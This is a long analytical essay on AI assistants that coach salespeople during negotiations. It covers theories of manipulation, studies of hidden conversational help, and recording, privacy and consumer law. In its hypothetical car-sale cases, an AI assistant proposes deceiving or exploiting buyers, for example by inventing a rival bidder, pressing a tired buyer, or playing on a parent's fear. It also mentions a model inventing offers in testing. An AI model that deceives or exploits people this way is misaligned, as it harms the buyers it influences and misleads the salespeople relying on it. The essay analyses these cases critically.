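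Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a broader form of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the decision, desires match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack wants Jill to be too anxious to resist, so he reminds her that she may lose her job, which may be true but is irrelevant to the decision.

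On this account, an emotional appeal is acceptable if the emotion fits. Noggle gives the example of describing starving children vividly so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight. The standard is what the influencer believes to be ideal, so a sincere person cannot be a manipulator. Noggle compares this to lying, since someone who honestly believes that the earth is flat doesn't lie by preaching it. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Nagging is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation is trickery, because a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening until a parent gives in has not tricked anyone.

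Nagging works by pressure, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug would be upsetting, and the patient, though not convinced, takes it to stay on good terms. Pressure cannot explain every case of manipulation, because Shakespeare's Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he plants a handkerchief to make him jealous. Ordinary bargaining also involves pressure that nobody would call manipulative. A buyer who says "ask more than eighteen and I'll buy the other car" presses the dealer with a plain fact. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness.

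Klenk's own account concerns what the manipulator doesn't care about. A person acts manipulatively if they:

- aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals any reasons for doing so.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence but now calls it indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan thoroughly. On this view, a parent who sings to get a toddler into a car seat is manipulating the child, because the child is too young to follow reasons and the parent is using whatever works. Klenk accepts this awkward result and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

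Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem.

### Eight suggestions in the car sale

The table applies the five accounts to advice a live assistant might give the salesperson. In each case, the salesperson follows the advice to get a better price, and the buyer doesn't know about the assistant. "Arguable" means the answer depends on the version of the account or on details of the case.

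| Suggestion | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite typical prices of similar cars | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ask "What matters most to you in a car?" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open high, at $19,500 | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Stay silent after the buyer's offer | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes |
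| Mirror the buyer's words to seem likeable | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Invent a rival bidder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Press for a decision when the buyer's voice sounds tired | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Use the buyer's fear for a child's safety, though both cars are equally safe | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two suggestions aren't manipulative on any of the accounts, but small changes could make them manipulative on some. If ten similar cars sold last month and the salesperson mentions only the three most expensive, every figure is true, but the buyer still gets a false idea of the market. A question can also have a disguised purpose. "Any plans for the weekend?" sounds like small talk, but the salesperson may be asking to find out whether the buyer needs a car by Friday.

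The accounts disagree most about the next three. A buyer can see that $19,500 is an opening price but may not notice its effect on their idea of a fair one. Giving an honest reason for the number, such as a recent service, would bring the tactic closer to persuasion. Silence gives the buyer time to think, but it can also make them uncomfortable enough to raise their offer. It reveals no reason to pay more, so on Klenk's account, a salesperson who uses it only because it works is manipulating the buyer. That seems a harsh description of keeping quiet, although Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

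Mirroring is harmless when the salesperson repeats the buyer's "by Friday?" to check a detail. Mirroring to seem likeable probably works only while the buyer doesn't notice it. Some philosophers would still see little wrong with it. Cohen, for example, argues that manipulation is not inherently bad and often acts as a "lubricant" in social life. But a salesperson who puts a nervous buyer at ease may also make that buyer less careful about the price.

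The last three are manipulative on most of the accounts, and where an account excludes one of them, the exclusion shows a weakness in that account. If manipulation must bypass reason, inventing a bidder does not count, because the lie works through the buyer's reasoning. If manipulation must be hidden, playing on the fear for a child does not count, because the buyer hears the appeal and may well recognise it. If manipulation must involve trickery, pressing a tired buyer, which need not involve anything false, counts only if trickery includes wearing down someone's resistance until they make a choice they would normally reject.

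Noggle would accept the remark about the child if the other car had no side airbags. Mentioning the missing airbags to a worried parent would draw attention to something relevant, even if it made the parent more afraid.

All three suggestions involve deceiving the buyer or using a weakness against them, which is close to Rudinow's definition of manipulation. Advice to do either is exploitative coaching. The tests in the law and in AI developers' rules don't always match this one.

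On Klenk's account, how an assistant chooses its advice also matters. The 2019 negotiation coach kept a tactic if it raised the predicted chance of a successful sale, whether or not the tactic gave the buyer useful information. Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulators as people who treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. A program like the coach may recommend honest price comparisons, then switch to a false deadline if its predictions change. A salesperson who passes on only the comparisons, because they inform the buyer, is not being manipulative.

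### Bluffing as part of the game

A salesperson might say that inventing a rival bidder is just part of selling cars. Albert Carr made the best-known case for this view in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. In passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares business to poker, where a bluff "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". He argues that business is an impersonal game with its own ethics, so the standards of religion don't apply to it.

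A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. Even if most businesspeople bluff, consider it acceptable, and would lose money if they stopped, those facts would explain why they bluff without showing that bluffing is right.

The comparison with poker works best for bluffs that everyone expects. The Theology of Work Project points out that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume everyone knows the rules. A buyer who hears "I can't go below seventeen" knows that salespeople say such things and can test the claim by offering $16,000. But the statement is still false if the dealer would take $14,000, and it works only if the buyer half believes it, so the convention only reduces the deception. "Someone's coming at four with $17,500" is worse because the buyer can't test it, and it raises the price only if they believe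 it.

Buyer and seller are also less evenly matched than Carr's comparison to poker implies. The salesperson bargains every day, while the buyer may do it once in several years. A buyer who needs a car to get to work also can't sit out the way a poker player can.

Poker also has rules about outside help. Players admire a good bluff, but getting advice on each hand through a hidden earpiece is cheating. The analogy therefore supports the salesperson's bluffs better than the live assistant. That could change if earpieces became as familiar in car sales as bluffs are now, because buyers would then know to guard against them.

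### Exploitation and manipulation

Exploitation differs from manipulation in that it concerns what someone gains from an agreement rather than how they secured it. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer analysed exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. He argued that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and both benefit. He suggested judging a price's fairness by comparing it with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where nobody is ignorant or under special pressure.

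Suppose a different buyer's car breaks down at night, and they must reach a hospital in another city by morning. The only open dealership asks $22,000 for a car that normally sells for $16,000, and the salesperson tells the buyer the price is high because they have no other choice. The buyer understands the deal and is glad to have the car. The dealer has exploited the buyer without tricking them.

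A buyer can also be manipulated into a fair deal. This happens if the salesperson in the original sale invents a rival bidder to get the buyer to accept $16,000, and that is the normal market price. The buyer even ends up $2,000 better off than if they had bought the other car. Most philosophers would still object to the lie, because a benefit to the victim doesn't settle whether manipulation is acceptable. For the same reason, they debate whether governments may manipulate people for their own good.

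A price of $17,500 is harder to judge. If similar cars usually sell for $18,000, as the other dealership's price suggests, the price isn't exploitative by Wertheimer's test, even if the salesperson got it by frightening an anxious buyer. If they usually sell for $16,000, the dealer has charged $1,500 more than the market price. The coaching could be exploitative in either case, because that depends on the tactics used.

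### Whether one-sided help is manipulative in itself

People often negotiate with help that the other side lacks, though the buyer might object to the dealer's live assistant for that reason alone, whatever it suggests. A dealer who brings a lawyer to a meeting has an advantage over a buyer who comes alone, but few people would call the lawyer's presence manipulative. The buyer can see the lawyer and can respond by speaking carefully, asking for more time or hiring one too.

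An expert's advantage is harder to see. A car salesperson with twenty years' experience may know from a buyer's first question roughly how the conversation will go. The buyer can't observe this, but they expect the salesperson to know more than they do about selling cars, and they can allow for it.

A closer parallel is a sales manager who listens in and whispers advice through a hidden earpiece. Many buyers would feel cheated if they found out, but that alone doesn't make every whispered suggestion manipulative. Under a test from Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If the manager whispers "brakes replaced in March" and the salesperson repeats it, the fact is just as good a reason to buy the car once the buyer knows where it came from.

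The concealment matters more when it affects what the buyer reveals. Suppose the salesperson walks away to fetch keys but leaves the microphone on the desk, and the buyer quietly tells their spouse, "We could go to eighteen." The manager hears this and tells the salesperson to hold firm. This works only because the buyer believed nobody was listening. The same would be true if an AI were listening instead of the manager, even if everything the salesperson said afterwards was honest.

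Giving the earpiece to the buyer instead also shows that inequality and manipulation are different. An assistant might narrow the gap between an inexperienced buyer and a professional salesperson. But if the buyer followed its advice to invent a lower offer from another dealership, the buyer would be manipulating the salesperson despite being the weaker party. Weaker parties may find manipulation especially tempting because they have fewer other ways to get what they want.

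One-sided help can still be unfair, especially if one group can always afford it and another cannot. Hiding the help may also be worse in some relationships than in others. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship between two people. A car buyer expects a dealer to bargain for profit, but would have more reason to feel betrayed if a close friend selling them a car used a hidden adviser.

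### Whether AI changes only the degree

AI may change how often and how well salespeople are advised during a negotiation, but it has little speed advantage over a manager speaking through an earpiece. A manager can speak as soon as a thought occurs, while some live assistants take several seconds. Both are faster than advice from a training course, and both let the salesperson act while the buyer is still tired or upset.

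Cost makes a larger difference. A manager who earns $25 an hour and listens for 40 hours a week costs about $4,300 a month. PitchKitchen's meeting add-on, described earlier, costs $15.99 a month for the same hours, or about nine cents an hour. Few dealerships would pay someone to listen to every sale, but almost any could afford software that does. A buyer who disliked one dealer's methods might then find the same assistant at the next dealership.

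Scale also lets software discover things that no salesperson could. Suppose one closing line earns $50 more per sale than another, on average, while prices vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $1,000. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1,000 / 50)² ≈ 6,300 sales per line

A salesperson who sells 15 cars a month would need about 70 years to test both lines. An assistant used by 1,000 such salespeople would have enough sales to test them in less than a month. It could find that a certain phrase works on people who have just mentioned a divorce, even if nobody had thought of that or intended to use it. Having that many more sales to learn from makes a new kind of targeting possible.

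Using software to infer emotions is a smaller change than it sounds, because people also read emotions, and neither people nor software do it reliably. A salesperson who presses a buyer because of an alert that the buyer is tired is still trying to exploit a weakness, even if the alert is wrong. Software does make it harder for buyers to protect themselves. They can keep a straight face to hide anxiety from a salesperson, but they may not know that a program is measuring the pitch of their voice.

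Buyers normally adapt to sales tactics by learning to distrust a pushy salesperson, bringing a friend or going home to think. They can't adapt to an assistant they don't know about, and they may not detect it from its effects. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker AI agent did not seem to notice that they were getting worse prices. The problem isn't unique to AI, since a manager secretly advising the salesperson would be equally hard to notice, but AI could make it routine.

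The fact that salespeople have always affected buyers' moods doesn't excuse an assistant that does so deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview. Similarly, a dealer can't avoid affecting a buyer's feelings in conversation, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to look for the moment when those feelings make the buyer easiest to overcharge.

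### Who is responsible when a person says the AI's line

Suppose the assistant suggests that a salesperson say "another buyer at four, seventeen-five", but there is no other buyer. A salesperson who knows this and repeats the line is lying, just as they would be if a colleague had suggested it.

The salesperson might instead believe the line because the assistant has access to the dealership's calendar. On Noggle's account, a sincere salesperson has not manipulated anyone, even though the buyer may pay more because of a falsehood. Responsibility then lies mainly with anyone who had reason to know that the assistant makes things up, such as a developer that had seen its model invent rival offers in testing or a dealer who had received complaints.

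Many salespeople would fall between these cases. They might suspect that the bidder doesn't exist but prefer not to check. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone without planning to mislead them, if they aim to get them to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. A salesperson would meet that description if they had already heard about three buyers coming at four o'clock and none had ever arrived.

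An assistant can also lead its user to manipulate someone without knowing it. Suppose it detects tiredness in the buyer's voice but tells the salesperson only "ask for the signature now". The salesperson politely asks, and the tired buyer signs. A manager giving the same advice would have known the reason for it, but here the salesperson didn't know the buyer was tired, and the software may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of such "unwitting manipulation" by people who mean no harm.

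Philosophers disagree about how to describe this case. If manipulation requires intent, the buyer may have suffered the effects of manipulation without anyone manipulating them. Some writers reply that technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Others trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. This last view is the most useful for assigning responsibility because it identifies people who could have acted differently. The developer decided what the model would learn to maximise. The dealer chose the product, told it to get the highest price, and may have turned on the emotion alerts.

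One person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. A dealer can be fully to blame for buying a tool that invents bidders, and a salesperson can also be fully to blame for repeating a claim they recognised as invented. But it would be unfair to rely on the salesperson as the only safeguard when they have a second or two to judge a line while the buyer waits. The dealer could help by choosing an assistant that shows its reasons. A salesperson who saw "buyer sounds tired, ask now" could decide not to ask, and would also be to blame if they went ahead.

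## Hidden assistants, disclosure and consent to recording

A buyer who knows that the salesperson has a live assistant has more reason to be skeptical of what they hear, avoid mentioning budgets and deadlines aloud, use their own chatbot, or buy elsewhere. Some philosophers think hiddenness is what makes an influence manipulative, but it also has practical effects that researchers can measure.

### People who speak someone else's words

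In 1977 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had students in New York hold conversations in which one person spoke words that another sent by radio. He called these speakers "cyranoids", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which an eloquent man whispers lines to a handsome suitor. In his later experiments, a hidden person listened to a conversation and dictated replies through an earpiece. The cyranoid repeated them to someone who thought the conversation was ordinary.

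*Voices off* (Holmes and Pick, 2019) reports that none of these listeners appeared to work out what was happening. One cyranoid, filmed in 1981, spoke slowly and with an odd rhythm, but the people she talked to showed no sign of suspicion. The evidence is thin, though, because Milgram never won funding for the project and died in 1984 before finishing it.

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". In one of their studies, 41 people expected a ten-minute chat with another participant, but a chatbot wrote the replies. Participants either read them on a screen or heard them from a woman who repeated them face to face. Of the 21 people who read the replies, 14 said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the woman.

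But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and people who met her felt less comfortable than those who read text. The chatbots of the time often made little sense, and replies averaged about four to six seconds. A car salesperson would be harder to catch, because they would mostly use their own words, current models write much better lines, and buyers expect salespeople to use scripts.

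Knowing that such assistants exist might not help a buyer detect one. In another of Corti and Gillespie's studies, people knew that their partner was either speaking a chatbot's words or pretending to. The words always came from a chatbot, but 22 of the 28 people who heard them from a person thought their partner was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read them as text.

### What people do when they know or suspect

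Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested an early form of live AI help. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text and randomly gave some people Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers they could send with a click. Partners rated people who used more smart replies as warmer and more cooperative. But the more people believed their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner. They were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

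Suspicion of AI use was correlated with harm but may not have caused it, since people may have suspected AI because their partner already seemed cold. The evidence that actual use helps is stronger because the researchers assigned access to AI at random. The findings suggest that someone who uses AI to seem friendlier does best when nobody suspects it.

In later experiments, researchers told people directly that AI was involved. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,905 people who played two-person games for money, with ChatGPT making some decisions on one player's behalf. When players knew that ChatGPT was deciding, 62% trusted the other side, compared with 74% when a person was deciding. The share who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and offers for splitting a sum of money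 fell by about 6%. When players did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did with people, even though they expected others to use the AI. People also handed slightly more decisions to ChatGPT when nobody could see them do it (41% against 38%).

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, the labelling experiment described earlier, found a larger effect on deal terms. All 2,234 participants were human, but in groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "human". The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted. Describing the AI as acting for a person made little difference, so people who send an AI to bargain for them may also get worse terms.

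In both experiments, the AI made the decisions or appeared to. *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026) tested a situation closer to the car sale. Some negotiators were told beforehand that their counterpart had trained with AI and might have live AI help. In the first study, 115 students negotiated with other students, and this claim was false. In the second, 290 working adults negotiated with a chatbot presented as a person. Negotiators could score up to 160 points.

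| | Not told about AI | Told about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women, first study | 112.2 | 94.4 |
| Men, first study | 105.2 | 108.6 |
| Women, second study | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| Men, second study | 86.8 | 93.1 |

There was no average effect, but women and men reacted differently in both studies (p = 0.045 and p = 0.006). The women's loss in the first study was only just significant (p = 0.047). Bahmani suggested that the news made women worry about confirming a stereotype, but the data did not support this explanation.

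These results complicate the case for disclosure, because a warning meant to protect the buyer could weaken them instead. But Bahmani's warning was unusually intimidating. It came with material on how AI can analyse the bargaining zone and predict concessions, and it gave people no way to respond. A buyer who hears "I have an AI in my ear, and I can take it out if you like" might react differently, but the experiments did not test such an offer.

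### Whether disclosure punishes honesty

If people treat AI users worse, a disclosure rule could leave those who obey it worse off. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss of trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to the abstract of their paper, *The transparency dilemma*.

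Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of online posts about AI in relationships, describes how such a discovery can make a partner doubt all their past exchanges. A car buyer who finds out about a salesperson's earpiece may similarly start to question everything the salesperson said.

That should encourage honesty only if exposure is likely. If disclosure costs a dealer D per sale, exposure costs C, and the chance of exposure is q, hiding the assistant pays whenever:

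q × C < D

Suppose disclosing the assistant lowers the average price by $200, and being found out hiding it costs the dealer $2,000 in refunds and lost customers. Hiding it is then more profitable if buyers find out in fewer than 10% of sales. The echoborg results suggest that few would find out just by listening. Dealers who ignored a voluntary disclosure norm would therefore tend to earn more than those who followed it. An enforced rule would at least put competing dealers in the same position.

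Part of the penalty may also be an intended effect of disclosure. If a buyer stops revealing their budget after learning about the assistant, the dealer loses money because the buyer is making a better-informed choice. The penalty is harder to defend when it falls equally on a salesperson who uses AI only to look up service records. The trust experiments can't separate these reactions.

The penalty isn't universal either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when they knew whether a language model had been involved. Without that information, they focused on looking for signs of AI writing. Many of these experts already favoured disclosure, and they had no money at stake, so car buyers may react differently.

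A second objection is that disclosure will become a notice nobody reads. A sign at the dealership entrance reading "we may use AI to improve our service" would satisfy a weak rule, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from it. Even a notice that people see may not protect them. In the book-buying experiment, the warning and labels made no significant difference to what people chose. A spoken notice just before the price discussion, with a real option to refuse, would probably do more than a sign.

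The assisted party's conscience is weak protection for the other party. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), interviewers with live AI help felt responsible for protecting interviewees and overriding the AI's insensitive prompts. But unlike an interviewer, a salesperson on commission may earn more when the other party makes a bad decision.

### One-party and all-party consent

An assistant has to hear the buyer to advise on what they say, so recording law may require disclosure even where no law on AI does. US federal law lets someone record a conversation if at least one participant consents, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states follow the same one-party rule. Chen and colleagues, who built the in-ear assistant described earlier, count 38 such states, though they assume that everyone in the conversation has agreed to the use of their own system. Under the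 one-party rule, the salesperson's consent is enough, and the buyer need not know.

All-party states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. In the earlier example of the microphone left on the desk, the salesperson is not a party to the buyer's whispered remark to a spouse, so cannot consent to recording it. Secretly recording that remark could break the law even in a one-party state.

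### California's wiretap suits

The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, but its wording suits claims against AI. The act requires everyone's consent to tap a telephone line or read a call's contents in transit (Section 631), and to use a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation, whether in person or on a call (Section 632). A victim can sue for $5,000 per violation, which is more than the whole $4,000 surplus in the car sale.

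Courts generally accept that a company is not wiretapping when it listens to its own calls. They disagree about whether the AI vendor is a separate listener or the company's tool, like a tape recorder. Under the "extension test", the vendor counts as a separate listener only if it uses what it hears for its own purposes. Under the "capability test", the vendor counts as one if it could do so, even if it doesn't.

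*Ambriz v. Google* concerns a product much like a live assistant. Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service, where Google's software allegedly kept analysing the call after a human agent took over, to give the agent real-time support. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 (Inside Class Actions, 2024), but the court let an amended version proceed on February 10, 2025. Google had argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its AI on the calls, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but the court rejected both arguments.

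The court chose the capability test because section 631 already has a separate clause about using intercepted information, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Requiring such use under the rest of the section too would have made that clause redundant. Google stated in its terms that it might use data from such calls, which made it plausible that it had the capability.

That ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Google had broken the law. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (August 6, 2026) reported that plaintiffs suing over the same product were opposing another Google motion to dismiss. They argue that Google itself needs callers' consent and cannot rely on the privacy policies of the companies being called.

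In November 2025, a federal court in San Diego also applied the capability test and let a case proceed against Invoca, whose software allegedly detected phrases and sentiment in calls. But in January 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim against RingCentral over live transcription and sentiment analysis of calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the plaintiff had sued only under federal law, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. AI analysis was part of the service RingCentral sold.

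Defendants have had some success in California too. In *Guerra v. Papa John's*, a federal magistrate judge ruled in June 2026 on section 632.7, which covers calls on mobile and cordless phones. Loeb & Loeb (2026), a law firm that advises companies on such cases, says the ruling limits how far the section applies to internet calls. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show real harm. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which an appeals court found no actual harm in routine website tracking. Secret listening is probably a stronger basis for a claim, since even the judge who dismissed the RingCentral case accepted that it resembled a traditional invasion of privacy.

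The suits most relevant to the car sale concern in-person conversations. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California cases in which patients say that AI tools recorded their medical appointments without consent, and that the resulting notes contained false statements that they had agreed. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes a complaint against a meeting assistant, which alleges that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants' knowledge. A sales assistant advertised as undetectable would invite the same complaint.

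A dealership could reduce its risk by running the assistant entirely on its own device, so that no outside company hears the buyer. That would weaken the claim that a vendor was eavesdropping, but section 632 would still prohibit the dealership itself from secretly recording a confidential conversation.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois regulates some uses of the voice separately from recording. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's "voiceprint". Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

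An ordinary recording is not necessarily a voiceprint. In June 2026, a federal judge let a claim against Meta continue because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained a woman's recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

There is a good argument that an assistant collects no voiceprint if it measures only the pitch and speed of a buyer's voice, but one that recognises returning customers by voice almost certainly does collect one. Diarisation, or working out who is speaking when, is less clear. It often turns each voice into a set of numbers, and a court might have to decide whether those numbers could be used to identify the buyer later.

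### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the assistant even if it saves no audio, because a transcript of an identifiable buyer is personal data, as is an estimate of their mood or price limit. The dealership needs a legal basis for processing this data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the buyer's interests do not override. Secretly using a buyer's anxiety to charge them more would be hard to justify as a legitimate interest.

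Article 13 requires the dealership to tell the buyer, when it collects the data, who is responsible for the data, what it is for, who receives it, how long the dealership will keep it and what rights the buyer has. A stated purpose such as "improving service" would probably be too vague for software that helps negotiate the price.

The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when a company uses it to uniquely identify someone, and that use usually requires explicit consent. Estimating that a buyer sounds anxious does not, by itself, uniquely identify the buyer. If the software inferred a condition such as depression, the equally strict rules for health data could apply.

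### What the car buyer would have to be told

Suppose the salesperson's assistant records the conversation in a closed office, sends the audio to an outside company and estimates the buyer's emotions. The table covers only recording and privacy law.

| What the buyer must learn | One-party state | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dealership is recording | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outside company receives the audio | No | Probably | Yes |
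| Software is estimating their emotions | No | Possibly | Yes |
| The AI is helping to negotiate the price | No | Unclear | Probably |

In a typical one-party state, the salesperson could say nothing. A state with its own biometric or privacy law might require more.

In California, the salesperson would need the buyer's consent before recording. Saying "we record our conversations" might not be enough, since Farley and Saladrigas warn that standard recording notices may not cover live analysis by another company. It would be safer to say, "We record this, and an outside company's AI analyses it as we talk. Is that all right?" California's consumer privacy law also requires larger businesses to say what kinds of personal information they collect and why. Section 632 might not apply on an open car lot, because other customers can overhear and the conversation might not count as confidential.

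German law is the strictest of the three. Section 201 of the criminal code makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to record someone's private speech without authorisation. It also prohibits using a listening device to hear private words meant for someone else, such as a buyer's whisper to their spouse. The dealership would therefore need permission to record as well as a GDPR notice. The EU AI Act separately requires disclosure of emotion recognition.

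The salesperson in Germany might have to say, "An AI is listening, estimating how you feel and helping me negotiate. May I record?" The buyer could later request a copy of their personal data, which would probably include the assistant's estimate that they would pay $18,000, but they might already have bought the car by then.

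## Consumer law and dark-pattern rules

Consumer law governs what a salesperson does with the information an assistant gets, while recording and privacy law mostly governs how the assistant gets it. Some of the newest consumer rules concern dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as making a subscription take one click to start and six pages to cancel. A salesperson's invented rival bidder for a car works much like a false "only 2 left" notice on a shopping site, but most dark-pattern rules cover only the website.

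### Why dark-pattern law misses a sales talk

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 to describe tricks on websites. A study that the European Commission published in 2022 found at least one on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU, according to *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a press release from the consumer organisation BEUC. There is no single legal definition. Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws use different verbs for the same thing, including "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert". The EU's Data Act describes dark patterns as "design techniques", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*.

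Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Interfaces here means software, including websites and apps. An online platform is a service that stores other people's content and shows it to the public, such as a marketplace or social network, so a dealership that advertises its own cars on its own website isn't one. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the EU's older consumer or data protection rules already cover.

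California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the "substantial effect" of undermining a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. This definition is limited to interfaces too, and its main effect is to invalidate consent that a business gets through a dark pattern. That could matter if the dealership asked the buyer to accept data collection on a tablet with a large "Agree" button and a tiny link for refusing, but the definition would not cover what the salesperson said next.

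Only the salesperson sees a live assistant's interface, while the buyer sees a person talking. If that interface used tricks to stop the dealership from cancelling its subscription, they would be dark patterns aimed at the software company's customer.

Conversation is also harder to police than a web page. An investigator can screenshot a hidden "cancel" button and show that millions of people saw the same page, but a salesperson says something different to each buyer, and usually nobody keeps a record. An AI assistant that stores its suggestions partly removes that difficulty, because an investigator could find that it had prompted a thousand salespeople to mention another buyer coming at four o'clock. Lawmakers could reasonably treat a tactic that software repeats on that scale as a design, even though people speak the words.

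### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, uses general laws to act against dark patterns. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that exceeds any benefit to consumers or competition.

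In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The total was a $1 billion penalty plus $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The penalty came under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online offers that keep charging people until they cancel.

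That law would not cover a car sold in person, and the settlement binds only Amazon. A dealership that also sold a monthly service plan online could face similar claims.

Section 5 has no such limit. It covers spoken claims, so the FTC could treat an invented rival bidder as deception. Pressing a tired buyer would be harder to challenge because it need not involve a false claim. The FTC would probably have to call it unfair, and the dealer would reply that the buyer could have avoided the harm by going home to sleep. The best answer is that people can't guard against software they don't know about, especially if it picks the moment when they are least able to resist.

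The FTC tried to set more specific rules for car dealers with its Combating Auto Retail Scams Rule, which would have banned misrepresentations about price and required dealers to get informed consent for every charge. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025 because the FTC had skipped a procedural step. California passed its own version later that year, with a three-day right to return most used cars that cost less than $50,000. That right may protect a tired buyer better than a ban on pressure would, because the buyer can return the car without proving that the dealer pressured them.

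Consumers cannot sue under Section 5. A cheated car buyer would normally sue under state consumer law, which allows private claims in nearly every state.

### The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers conversation, since it applies to anything a trader says, does or leaves out in direct connection with selling to a consumer, online or in person. BEUC calls it a "safety net" because it applies in every sector.

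Article 6 bans misleading acts. A statement is misleading if it is false, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. A salesperson who mentions only the three most expensive of ten recent sales could break the rule without saying anything untrue. Article 7 bans misleading omissions, which leave out information the average consumer needs. A regulator could argue that the consumer needs to know about the assistant, although dealers don't normally have to disclose how they prepare to bargain.

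The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is trying to force an immediate decision by falsely claiming that a product, or a particular offer, will be available for only a very limited time. An authority doesn't have to show that a practice on this list affected anyone's choice. The UK, which has left the EU but kept similar rules, has used them against false urgency. The law firm Ashurst reports action against mattress companies for countdown timers and against hotel platforms for scarcity claims.

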